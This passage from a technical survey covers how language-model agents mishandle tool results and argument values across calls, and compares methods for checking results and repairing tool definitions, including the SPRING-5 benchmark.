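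These low rates apply to short results in single exchanges. In the much longer tasks that Barke and colleagues examined, misread results were a common cause of failure. The rate also seems to vary by subject. Excluding the Llama models, the typical model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, as measured by a strict program that looks for the exact value. Soni suggests that models may use share prices and company valuations they remember instead of the returned ones. For the share-price assistant, a simple program would catch such substitutions by comparing the figures in the answer with those in the result.

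ToolFailBench rewards a model for accepting a surprising value from a tool. In real use, though, a surprising value can be a sign that the tool is broken, and a model that always accepts what it receives will pass the error on.

### Do models notice when a result is wrong?

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, managing files and trading shares, over 1,920 trials. In some trials, the model received an explicit error for a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In others, the call succeeded but returned an altered result, for example with a number changed by 20% to 60% or an item removed from a list. The rest had no added fault.

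The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally. Some apparent detections of wrong values may therefore be false alarms that coincided with a fault. Detection rates for the three kinds of explicit error were within one percentage point of one another, which suggests that the models were responding to the error message itself.

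Carelessness doesn't explain all of the 58.8%, because no reader could tell that an altered figure is wrong if it is believable and the tool is its only source. The study also relied on what the models wrote, so a model that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as missing it. Another model scored the responses and agreed with a person in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

Each of the three reasoning models detected fewer problems than the ordinary model from the same family, by 9.3 points on average. The difference was clearest for Qwen, while the difference for DeepSeek could have been due to chance.

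Kraishan then added a line to the prompt of two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants, telling them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate across all faults rose by 0.6 percentage points in one variant and 2.5 in the other, and both increases could be due to chance. For plausible wrong values, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

### Why a warning worked in an earlier study

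A similar line worked better for Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) in *Tools Fail*. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems together with the output of a broken calculator, which changed a digit, the size or the sign of the right answer. In some prompts, they warned the model that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output. The table shows the percentage of problems each model answered correctly.

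| Model | Answering at once: no warning | Answering at once: warning | Reasoning first: no warning | Reasoning first: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 53 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 82 | 86 | 89 |
| Command-R | 16 | 14 | 29 | 42 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 76 | 60 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84 | 90 | 93 | 95 |

Kraishan suggests that the difference arose because Sun and colleagues' models examined a single output on request, while Kraishan's had to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task. This may be part of the reason, but another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that it isn't the main one. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to accept or reject the outputs of two tools in a simulated household robot, one that identified objects and one that planned movements. The models again judged one output at a time, but the warning changed their scores by two points or less in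 seven of eight comparisons and improved the eighth by six.

A better explanation is that the models could check the calculator's work. A model can redo a sum, or at least see that the sign or the last digit is wrong, but it can't redo a database search without the tool. Sun and colleagues found that models caught errors more easily in problems they could solve themselves, although the larger models also caught most errors in problems they couldn't solve.

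Dip and colleagues' counting tasks support this explanation. In their main test, a catalogue returned only a number, so the model had nothing to compare it with. When the catalogue had a fault, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. Prompting the models to be cautious lowered this rate only to 73.3%, and a checklist based on Sun and colleagues' work lowered it only to 72.3%.

The studies also differed in prompt wording and models. Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool could be wrong, whereas Kraishan only asked for a check. In the calculator test, GPT-3.5 gained the most, while GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 gained no more than six points. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

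A warning makes sense where the model has something to check the result against, such as a total listed beside the items that should add up to it. But when Sun and colleagues asked models only whether the calculator's output was right, the warning led the smaller models to reject many correct outputs.

### Describing the result

The simplest fix for a missing unit or an unclear score is to state the unit or explain the score. An MCP server can declare an output schema and return structured data that matches it, but the model may not receive the data in that form. According to *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026), the MCP specification recommends that servers also send the data as text for older applications, and it doesn't require every application to pass the same version to the model. A team that adds an output schema should therefore check what its application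 gives the model.

Kate and colleagues tested something close to an output schema by generating a schema from each API response and adding it to the prompt. All 15 models then wrote better extraction code, and 7 got better at direct reading, with gains of up to 12%. These schemas described structure and types but didn't explain what the values meant. In one case a schema correctly listed a price as a string, but only the data showed that each price began with "USD", which a program has to remove before it can add the prices up. The results support giving models a schema to help them find and parse fields. Kate and colleagues did not test the benefit of written explanations or of MCP's own output schemas.

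Developers can also add fields that state the unit and whether the result is complete. For the share-price tool, a wrapper could return this alongside the rows:

```json
{
  "currency": "USD",
  "price_basis": "adjusted for splits and dividends",
  "first_date": "2026-03-02",
  "last_date": "2026-03-31",
  "total_count": 22,
  "returned_count": 22
}
```

A model asked for Apple's actual closing price could see from `price_basis` that these figures are adjusted. If `returned_count` is lower than `total_count`, the application can fetch the rest or require the answer to mention the gap. *Extending ResourceLink* (2025) recommends a similar comparison for large datasets in MCP. Singh and colleagues recommend that tools disclose their limits in machine-readable form. Neither paper measures whether this makes answers more accurate. The fields take little work to add, but the wrapper has to fill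 them from the returned data. If it copies the dates from the request, they will look right even when the API has ignored the requested dates.

### Checking the result with a program

A program can test a result against rules that should always hold. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a system that learns such rules from normal results, for example that prices are positive or that an order's status is one of a few known words. When a result breaks a rule, the system adds a warning, lists other tools that could do the same step, and leaves the decision to the model.

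They tested it on 80 tasks from ToolMaze, each with a planted silent fault. Zhu, Ma and colleagues built this benchmark to study how agents recover from faulty tools (*When Tools Fail*, 2026). Across four models, completed runs rose from 35 to 90 out of 320. In a separate test, the gain disappeared without the list of other tools, so the models needed an alternative more than a description of the fault.

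A simpler version, tested with one model, checked results only against a schema. The model completed 21 of the 80 tasks with this check, 13 with no check and 25 with the learned rules. The schema check produced more warnings than the learned rules (166 against 111), and far fewer of them offered the model a choice of alternatives. Chance could explain the difference between 21 and 25, so a plain schema check may be a reasonable start.

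Both versions can catch only the faults their rules cover. Panthi and Abdelfattah also planted faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules, and the system detected 46% of them. On one model, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in believable text, and the warnings didn't raise the number of completed tasks.

Dip and colleagues found a way to test a count without knowing the right answer. Let N(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. For any second condition B,

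N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples and the API ignores a filter for blood samples. Searches for all human samples, those from blood, and those not from blood each return 120. The last two counts should add up to the first, but they add up to 240, so the program can detect the error. The check needs two extra searches, and it can raise a false alarm if some records don't say whether the sample is blood.

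The authors compared several responses to a failed check. The table gives averages for seven open models.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers when the API is faulty | Right answers when it works |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count and accept only checked ones | 1.7% | 84.9% |

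Most models reported the count even when warned that it had failed a test. Letting models give no answer helped on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count worked for every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 0%.

The warnings in Panthi and Abdelfattah's test probably worked better because those tasks often had another tool that could supply the data. In the catalogue test, the fault repeated on every call. Withholding the count prevented wrong answers but did not produce right ones, and correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The method's effect also depends on the kind of fault, and on six new kinds it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

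A much simpler check did recover the right data. The program compared each parameter with the API's published list and rejected any that weren't on it, so the model saw an error and could try again. On the nine real APIs with one wrong filter name in the documentation, right answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, and wrong ones fell from 89.8% to 21.0%. Typed tools with a strict parameter schema worked nearly as well, with 66.3% right.

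Most of the remaining errors came from APIs that take their filters inside a single search string, where checking parameter names can't catch them. The check also can't detect a bad value under a valid name. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong even with the check. Dip and colleagues then had the program repeat each search with a different value for the filter. If the count didn't change, the API was probably ignoring the filter. This reduced wrong answers to 20%, mostly because the models gave no count instead of a wrong one.

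## Keeping track of values across calls and turns

Many questions take several tool calls to answer, and users often add or change details along the way, so the model has to carry values from one step to the next. It can lose a value or use the wrong one even when every tool works.

### Where a value comes from

The value of an argument can come from the user, an earlier tool result, a default in the tool definition or the model's own guess. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, describe a correct value as

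*v* = *t*(*e*),

where *e* is the source and *t* is a transformation, such as copying, reformatting or inference. When a user asks the share-price assistant about "last March", the source is the user's phrase, and the transformation turns it into "2026-03-01".

A check that accepts only values from the conversation would reject many correct ones, such as defaults. In a benchmark of single requests that includes errors made by real models, 77% of the values that matched a default were correct, compared with 75% of the values that appeared in the conversation.

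Applications often shorten old tool results to save context, which can also remove the source of a value before the model needs it. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, an agent arranging a rental car receives a search result of 8,560 characters, and the right vehicle's ID begins at character 2,946. When the researchers showed four checking models only the first 1,000 characters, all four rejected the correct ID. An agent with the same shortened result would have to search again or guess.

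Keeping the whole history doesn't fully solve the problem. *LongFuncEval* (2025) reports losses of 13% and 40% as conversations get longer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in their context.

### The right tool and the wrong record

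Suppose the share-price assistant also has the tools `search_companies` and `get_annual_report`. A user asks for Apple's revenue last year, and the search returns two records:

```json
[
  {"id": "C-2047", "listing_id": "L-881", "name": "Apple Hospitality REIT, Inc."},
  {"id": "C-0193", "listing_id": "L-112", "name": "Apple Inc."}
]
```

The model takes the first ID and calls `get_annual_report` with `{"id": "C-2047"}`. The ID exists and the call fits the schema, so the tool returns a revenue figure, but for the wrong company, one that owns hotels. If the result contains only numbers, the model can't detect the mistake. A check for invented values won't catch it either, because the ID came from a real search result.

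The definition contributes to this failure if it describes the parameter only as "The ID". The model then has to guess which tool supplies the ID, which field to copy and how to choose between records. A fuller definition could answer all three questions:

```json
"company_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "The id field (not listing_id) from search_companies. Use the record whose full name matches the company the user means. If more than one could match, ask the user."
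}
```

This makes the model much less likely to copy the wrong field, but it could still choose the wrong record. The tool should therefore return the company's name with the figures, so the model can check the name against the request.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) includes a real case of an unclear identifier. An agent had to turn on logging for a service called `admin-api` and then create a task to validate the change. The tool for creating the task had a parameter called `reference_id`. The agent filled it with the ID of the change, "CHG-DIAG-013", but the tool required the name of the service. The parameter's name could describe either value. In this case the tool rejected the call, so the error was visible.

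Other failures produce no error message. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tested agents in office workflows. One agent invented a user ID for an employee, and the database never recorded the assignment. Another used the wrong kind of identifier to search for an existing incident, found nothing, and created a new incident instead of updating the old one.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured how often models choose the wrong record. They wrote 60 tasks involving emails, calendars, documents, customer accounts and issue trackers, and ran them on five models. When the models had to act immediately, they chose the right tool every time but the wrong record in 26% of runs. Giving the models a list of matching records left the rate at 26%.

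Most of the tasks were designed to be confusing, so ordinary requests should produce fewer errors. The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Models chose the wrong calendar event in every run where the right one depended on its date or version. When people or objects shared a name, they chose wrongly in 20% of runs. They made no errors with similar document versions or customer accounts.

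### When users change or add details

*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep up with a user who changes a request. It uses 1,063 tools based on the functions of popular phone apps, and requests modelled on anonymised user logs. In those logs, 76% of requests were shorter than 10 tokens, so users often had to supply details later. Language models wrote much of the test data, and people checked it.

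In one example, a user asks for train tickets and gives the departure station, destination, date and seat class over several turns. The user may correct the destination before the model makes the call. Or the user may ask about a different destination after the call, and the model then has to change that argument and keep the other three.

The main measure is the progress rate, the share of a conversation's turns that the model gets right before its first mistake. The table compares each kind of change with matching conversations in which the user changes nothing.

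| Model | No change | Changed before the call | No change | Changed after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.7% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.3% | 62.0% | 65.7% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% | 45.8% | 51.7% | 41.8% |

Corrections before the call made little difference to the strongest models. Changes after the call lowered the progress rate of all ten models by 6 to 12 points. GPT-4o lost the most, although the paper describes it as less affected than others. The paper suggests that models treat the task as finished once they make the call.

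Part of this drop probably comes from how the score is calculated. A change after the call adds a turn, so a model that goes wrong after two turns scores 50% in a four-turn conversation but 40% in a five-turn one.

Users also refer to information indirectly, for example by giving a travel date as the time mentioned in a Facebook message. These indirect references lowered the progress rate by 4 to 14 points. The models in this study are now old, and the conversations were fixed in advance, so a model couldn't ask its own clarifying questions.

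### Inventing a missing value

The 2024 benchmark NoisyToolBench tested models on unclear instructions like those real users write. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, it found that models tended to make up a plausible value for a missing parameter instead of asking for it. It attributed this to models being trained to predict the next token. A model that has begun to write a call tends to complete it, and a typical city or date is a likely continuation.

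*Asking Earns Nothing* found that newer models still often guess. Small models have particular trouble. In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B completed only 9% of multi-turn conversations with missing parameters. Training it to diagnose and repair failed calls raised the completion rate to 13.5%.

When a request leaves out a required parameter, a model can also fill it with a real value that belongs somewhere else. *System 1 agents* (2026) counted invented and misplaced values in four agents built to run locally. On incomplete requests, none of the agents invented a value for a required parameter, but each filled one with a value from elsewhere in the context two to six times. These counts are too small to compare the agents, but they suggest that checking whether a value appears in the context isn't enough, because the value must also refer to the right thing.

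### Keeping a record of current values

An application can store the current values outside the conversation, together with their sources. For a question about Apple's shares last March, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "ticker": {"value": "AAPL", "source": "user, turn 1: Apple"},
  "start_date": {"value": "2026-03-01", "source": "user, turn 1: last March"},
  "end_date": {"value": "2026-04-01", "source": "user, turn 1: last March"}
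}
```

If the user then asks "What about April?", the application replaces both dates and keeps the ticker. The model no longer has to infer which dates in the conversation still apply.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested a simple form of this record. At every turn, the model writes as much of the call as it can. A program checks this draft against the tool definition to find what is missing, and the model asks the user for it. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to work this way and another to ask questions first and write the call only at the end. On 100 conversations of a kind not used in training, the copy that wrote drafts at every turn completed 84% of tasks, compared with 68% for the other copy.

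Both copies could ask questions, so the draft call probably accounts for most of the difference between them. But the comparison covers one small model, and both methods required training. Prompting a model for a draft might achieve less, because models without this training often put too much in the first draft. Llama 3.1 8B included parameters that didn't belong in the call in 37% of cases at the first turn and 15% at the last. For GPT-4o, the figures were 8.5% and 6.6%. A team that tries this should therefore have the program remove any value without a source before checking for missing values.

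*StateAlign* (2026) applies a similar idea in training, using examples that include an explicit task state. With Qwen3-8B, its largest advantage over a competing training method was on requests with missing parameters. Teams that train their own models could use this method, but the paper doesn't test the effect of giving an existing model such a record.

### Restating the request before each step

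In a long conversation, the user's original request and the rules that apply to it can end up far from the point where the model writes its next call. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) introduces IRMA, a system that repeats the user's earlier messages in the model's input and adds a checklist of relevant rules and a short list of suitable tools. A program stores the messages, while language models write the checklist and the tool list.

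IRMA was tested with GPT-4o on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with five runs per task. Its average success rate was higher than that of ordinary function calling on airline tasks (47.2% versus 42.4%) but lower on retail tasks (58.3% versus 60.5%). The paper reports a small overall gain because it weights the two areas equally. If every task counts equally, both methods succeed about 55% of the time.

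IRMA's benefit was in consistency. With it, GPT-4o succeeded in all five runs on about 43% of tasks. The paper's abstract puts this 12.7 points above function calling, while a later passage about the full set of tasks puts it 10 points above. This might matter more than a higher average to a team whose assistant handles the same request correctly only some of the time.

IRMA needs extra model calls to write its lists, but its successful conversations were about three turns shorter than with function calling in retail tasks and about one turn shorter in airline tasks. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from restating the user's constraints. Storing the user's messages is the part that takes the least compute to copy, since it needs no model.

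### Labelling values with their source

If the model labels a call, a program can copy that call's output into later calls so that the model doesn't have to. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) tested models on more than 1,800 tasks in which one call uses the output of another. In one task, an artist wants to paint a circle that covers half of a square poster. The model first calls a tool for the area of the square and labels the call `var_0`. The next call divides `$var_0.result$` by 2, and the program replaces that reference with the area. Each definition also lists the tool's output fields, so the model has their names before it makes a call.

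GPT-4o reproduced the expected sequence of calls in 28% of tasks and reached the right answer in 60%. Most of the open models had probably never seen this notation in training. DeepSeek-V3's share of right answers rose from 43% to 60% when the prompt contained three worked examples instead of one. The study shows how to use labels, but it doesn't measure how much they help, because Basu and colleagues didn't compare them with ordinary copying. A reference prevents only copying errors. In the Apple example, a model could still refer to the ID in the first record when it needed the one in the second.

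*CallNavi* (Song, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) includes similar chains of calls, such as finding a package's ID and then using it to look up the delivery. GPT-4o's calls matched the expected ones for 80% of the easy questions and 39% of the hard ones. But the scoring excluded values that depended on an earlier call, so the drop reflects trouble with choosing and ordering calls and doesn't measure how often a model passes on the wrong ID.

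The best controlled test of source labels uses a model that checks arguments. In DeRef, Ma and colleagues' method, a second model is given the whole history but not the proposed value. It predicts the value and records its source, and the checker uses this record to judge the proposed value. The score below is the probability that the checker ranks a correct value above a wrong one, so 50% is chance. The results are for Qwen3.8-27B, the largest checker, on tasks with several steps and long tool results.

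| What the checker receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Shortened history | 78.9% |
| Full history | 85.5% |
| Shortened history and the expected value | 90.9% |
| Shortened history and the full note, including the source | 95.1% |

Most of the gain came from stating the expected value. When the note included a value, removing the rest of the note lowered the score by only 1.4 points. The explanation mattered more when the program couldn't extract a value from the note.

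The checkers also followed wrong notes. When the researchers replaced the correct value in a note with a wrong one, acceptance of correct arguments fell by 15 to 57 points on the two benchmarks that contain real models' errors. DeRef also needs another model to read the whole history, which adds cost to each call. The study scored the checkers' verdicts on single arguments and didn't measure whether agents completed more tasks.

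*ToolLIFT* (2026) trains models to label each argument as either a direct value or a reference to an earlier call. A value with the wrong kind of source earns no reward, even if the value itself is right.

### Asking the user

If a required value has no source, the assistant should normally ask for it. The harder case is a value with several possible sources, such as two companies called Apple. Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a rule for this. The system scores how well each record fits the request, and the model may act only if the best score is above a minimum *τ* and leads the second-best by at least *δ*:

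*s*₁ > *τ* and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > *δ*.

In their experiment, the models received prompts to compare the candidates this way, without a separate scoring program. Wrong-record actions fell from 26% of runs to none. Task completion also fell, from 74% to 31.7%. A second version, which also required evidence for each choice, completed 26% of tasks.

This comparison exaggerates the loss, because a run ended as soon as the model asked a question. A real user would often have answered, and the model could then have finished the task. The number of questions is a better measure of the rule's downside. The first version stopped to ask in 205 of 300 runs, although only 25 runs involved requests that couldn't be resolved without the user. Judging by the results without the rule, the model would probably have been right in at least 127 of those 205 runs if it had acted. The paper reports no unnecessary questions,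 but it counts them only on tasks it had labelled as unambiguous.

Mishra and colleagues also wrote a prompt, FACT, that instructs the model to gather information by asking questions before it calls a tool. The prompt avoided some failed calls, but adding it to GPT-4o's ordinary function calling lowered performance by 12%. They observed that the model could forget the rules and the available tools in long conversations.

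A general instruction to ask more questions is therefore risky. A program can make the model ask when a required value is missing, and the model can address less serious doubts in its answer. For requests that only read data, Suresh Babu and Indukuri suggest showing the user several candidates. The share-price assistant could give the figures for Apple Inc. and name the company, so that a user who meant the hotel owner would notice. A question is usually worth the delay before an action that changes a record. It should list the candidates and their differences, because "Which Apple?" doesn't show the user what the options are.

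### Keeping failed attempts out of the conversation

A failed call leaves wrong arguments and an error message in the conversation, and the model may later reuse them. RETO avoids this by repairing calls outside the main conversation. Zhe and colleagues report that RETO used 70% to 85% fewer tokens than ToolLLaMA with a search method that explores several paths. Some of that difference may come from the two systems using different models, and from RETO showing the model fewer tools at each step. Their test of the repair step removed it completely, so it can't show whether hiding failed attempts is better than leaving them in the conversation.

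A simpler option is to leave failed results in the conversation and tell the model not to use them. The prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) forbids copying incomplete fields from failed results and tells the model to reuse verified values exactly. These rules are part of a longer prompt, and the benchmark doesn't measure their effect.

Removing every record of a failed call could also make the model more likely to repeat it. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents increasingly repeated failed calls as conversations grew longer. A sensible compromise is to keep the full attempt in the developer's log and give the model one line, such as "`get_annual_report` rejected L-112: not a company ID". That line identifies the call to avoid without including the whole failed exchange.

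## Repairing definitions from call records and testing the repair

Developers can also find errors in a tool definition by reading the failed calls in their logs. They can then rewrite the definition by hand, but a team with hundreds of tools may want a language model to do this work. Researchers have built several systems for this, which differ mainly in what the model gets to read. That limits the faults it can find.

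### Five automatic repair methods

The simplest method uses only the existing documentation. In *EASYTOOL*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT condense each tool's documentation into a short statement of purpose, then write a sample scenario with arguments for each function. They checked the sample arguments by running them. On ToolBench, this cut the average length of the documentation from 2,530 tokens to 748. The share of requests that GPT-4 answered successfully rose from 46% to 70%, as judged by GPT-4 itself.

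These gains have not carried over reliably to newer models. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 with the original descriptions and then with EASYTOOL's versions. On StableToolBench, EASYTOOL's versions did worse than the originals. The share of successful steps fell from 73.0% to 67.4% in one set of single-step requests and from 50.7% to 41.4% in one set of multi-step requests. On RestBench, a test with film and music APIs, EASYTOOL's versions did better. The share of requests completed rose from 49.5% to 52.5% for film and from 34.9% to 43.2% for music.

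Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to EASYTOOL's prompts being tuned for older models, but that doesn't explain why the same prompts helped the same model on RestBench. The original text probably matters too, since condensing it helps when it removes clutter but hurts when it removes a detail the model needed.

*From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced DRAFT, a method in which a model makes up inputs, calls a tool with them and rewrites the tool's documentation based on what comes back. According to *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), the model also suggests what to try next with each rewrite, and the process stops for each tool once further changes would be redundant. *PLAY2PROMPT* (2025) describes a similar trial-and-error method that also produces examples of working calls.

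Neither method needs a set of correct answers. Trial calls can reveal that the share-price tool returns nothing when both dates are the same. They are less likely to reveal that a returned price is adjusted for dividends, because a plausible number doesn't prompt further checks. PLAY2PROMPT also tests one tool at a time and can't produce long IDs that have to come from another tool, so it would work poorly on a tool like `get_annual_report`, which needs a company's ID.

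DocsChisel revises tool definitions using whole tasks that failed. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a model each failed call record and the correct outcome. The model explains the failure, links it to part of the definition, and decides whether to add, remove or reword that part. The system then reruns the tasks with the new text and repeats the process, up to five times by default. The system considers a new version only if that version does at least as well as the original on separate validation tasks.

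DocsChisel raised the success rate by an average of 95.89% relative to the original definitions, on 829 requests it had not used for repair. This seems to be an average of relative gains, so it heavily weights areas where the original definitions rarely worked. For example, a rise from 5% to 20% counts as a 300% gain. Repairing a tool took 12.65 minutes on average and made its definition 24% longer.

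The results depended heavily on which model rewrote the definitions. A GPT-4o agent completed 56% of data-analysis tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them, but only 21% when GPT-4o had. The study also had too few validation requests per tool to show reliably whether a rewrite was better. It had 207 requests for 74 tools, or about three per tool (somewhat more where one request involved several tools).

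Lu and colleagues also found that the same change can help one model and hurt another. Removing the labels that mark parameters as optional lowered the success rate for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 17 kinds of information they tested, 12 helped some of these three models and hurt others. They describe repeated runs for their main test but not for this one, so some of these differences may be noise.

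A new tool has no call records yet, which is a problem for all methods that learn from them. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Trace-Free+, to improve a definition without any. Early in training, 90% of the examples came with a summary of real calls, and later only 10% did. This was meant to teach the model which details usually matter, such as value ranges and when not to use a tool, so that it could supply them for tools it had never seen.

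GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of StableToolBench's multi-step requests with Trace-Free+'s descriptions and 33.5% with the originals. It completed 41.5% with descriptions produced by an ordinary prompt containing general advice on writing them, and these worked slightly better than Trace-Free+'s on single-step requests. Trace-Free+ had a much clearer advantage on RestBench's film requests, where GPT-4.1 completed 74.9% with its descriptions, 58.0% with those from the prompt and 49.5% with the originals. A team could reasonably try the prompt before training a model.

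Like ACE, Trace-Free+ makes no trial calls, so it can get a tool's rules wrong. The original definition of one gaming tool gave `limit` a default of 50. Trace-Free+ added that the server rejects any value above 100, although it had no record of the server doing so. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may make up allowed ranges like this one, and they haven't measured how often it does. An invented maximum could stop an agent from requesting data that the tool would have returned.

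### Twenty tools with one fault each

These studies used different tools, models and tasks, so their gains can't be compared directly. *SPRING-5*, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests several repair methods on the same faults. It has 20 tools and 344 tasks. Each tool comes with a definition containing one deliberate fault, a correct definition written by hand, and a program that runs the calls. The methods repair the definitions using call records from half of the tasks, and the other half test the repaired definitions. They can rewrite descriptions but can't add, remove or rename parameters.

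In nine tools, the faulty definition is unclear about what the result means. In five it omits a rule that links two parameters, in four it omits the form a value must take, and in two it omits a limit on using the tool. The author picked these 20 tools from 100 candidates and preferred rules that a competent engineer wouldn't guess. Definitions in ordinary use probably contain easier faults, so a gain on SPRING-5 may not be the same size on them.

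Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and the stronger Sol, attempted the tasks. With the faulty definitions, Luna gave a wrong answer in 1,597 of 2,644 runs. The record contained no rejected call, refusal or retry for 54% of Luna's wrong answers and 50% of Sol's. A developer who reviews only the records with one of these events would therefore miss about half of the wrong answers.

It was also hard to predict which faults would be silent. Six tools the author designed to fail silently often produced errors or refusals, while four tools designed around other faults mostly failed silently. To find out which faults are silent, a team has to check answers against known correct ones.

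### Measuring a repair

SPRING-5 scores a definition by the number of calls the model makes. Each task has an ideal number of calls, which is what a correct solution needs. A right answer costs the calls the model actually made. A wrong answer costs 25 calls, the most that the benchmark allows, no matter how many the model made. Without this penalty, a model that gave up after two calls would look cheaper than one that solved the task in six. The two measures are:

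cost index = calls charged / ideal calls

gap closed = (index before repair − index after repair) / (index before repair − 1)

A perfect cost index is 1. If the gap closed is 0%, the repair changed nothing, and if it is 100%, the model now solves every task with the ideal number of calls.

Suppose a team tests the share-price tool on eight questions that each need one call. The definition doesn't mention that the results leave out the end date, and the model gets three questions wrong. The five right answers account for 5 calls and the three wrong ones for 75, or 80 in total. The ideal is 8 calls, so the cost index is 80/8 = 10.

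The team then rewrites the definition, and the model gets only one question wrong. The seven right answers account for 7 calls and the wrong one for 25, so the index falls to (7 + 25)/8 = 4. The repair closes (10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or two thirds, of the gap.

The repair also cut wrong answers by two thirds, from three to one. The two figures match because each right answer took one call, so the whole gap comes from penalties. In SPRING-5, penalties make up 93% to 97% of all the calls counted, so the cost index mostly measures how many tasks fail. On the 60 tasks that every method solved, the model used 1.43 calls per right answer with the faulty definitions and 1.02 with the correct ones, a reduction of only 0.41 calls.

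### More call records made better repairs

The table shows how much of the gap each method closed for Luna. SPRING-5 rebuilt EASYTOOL and DRAFT to fit the benchmark, so the table compares their approaches, not the original systems.

| Method | What the rewriting model reads | Gap closed | 95% interval | Tokens used for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASYTOOL | The definition | 1.0% | −10.3% to 12.3% | 12,000 |
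| DRAFT | Results of its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% | 146,000 |
| Continuous repair | One call record at a time, 24 in all | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% | 222,000 |
| Single rewrite | All 172 call records | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% | 156,000 |
| Labelled rewrites | All call records, marked right or wrong | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% | 475,000 |

EASYTOOL closed almost none of the gap because the missing rule wasn't in the text it read, and better writing couldn't recover it. This is common in ordinary software too. SPRING-5 cites a 2020 study of 5,334 parameters with a rule attached, which found that for 86.2% of them the rule appeared only in the code.

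In continuous repair, the system reviews a call record when something in it looks wrong, such as an error or a repeated call. If the rewriting model proposes new text, the system tests it against the old text before using it. In the single rewrite, the model reads all of a tool's records, about nine on average, whether or not anything looks wrong. It then writes a new definition once, and the system uses it without testing it first.

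The single rewrite did better mainly because it used more records. With only 20 records, one per tool, it closed 14.2% of the gap. Continuous repair closed 10.6% in the same experiment using 23 records, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With 60 records the single rewrite closed 24.9%, and with all 172 it closed 34.0%. In a separate run with 100 records, it closed 29.3%.

Continuous repair could have read up to 60 records but read only 23, because few runs set off its trigger. A trigger that fires only on errors and retries misses the half of wrong answers that produce neither. Several records probably also help the rewriting model distinguish a general rule from a quirk of one task, for example by comparing calls that worked with calls that didn't.

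The method is simple for a team that has logged its tool's calls. The team gives a capable model the definition and all of the call records, including those that look normal, and asks for one rewrite. The team needs permission to keep the records, which may contain users' data. The tool must also have behaved the same way throughout the period the records cover, or the rewrite could mix old rules with new ones.

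With labels showing which answers were right, the figure rose to 58.2%. SPRING-5 attributes the increase to the labels, but the labelled method also used repeated rounds of rewriting and three times as many tokens. Some of the gain may have come from the extra rounds. Few teams have a label for every call in their logs, but a person could check a sample of the answers, starting with those from the most important tools.

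An acceptance test can also make the repair less effective if it uses records that could have informed the rewrite. One version of the single rewrite reserved 30% of the repair tasks for comparing the new text with the old before adopting it. This version closed 25.5% of the gap, compared with 33.9% for the version that used every record for the rewrite. A team with few records might do better to use them all for the rewrite and collect new cases for the test.

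Sometimes the easiest repair is to the error message, which a developer who controls the tool can often change in minutes. Two of SPRING-5's tools are identical except that only one includes a way forward in its message when it rejects a call. With faulty definitions, Luna's cost index was 11.6 for the tool with the helpful message and 25.0 for the other. The maximum is 25, so Luna failed essentially every task with the unhelpful message. This is only one pair of tools, but the difference is large.

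### How to test a repair

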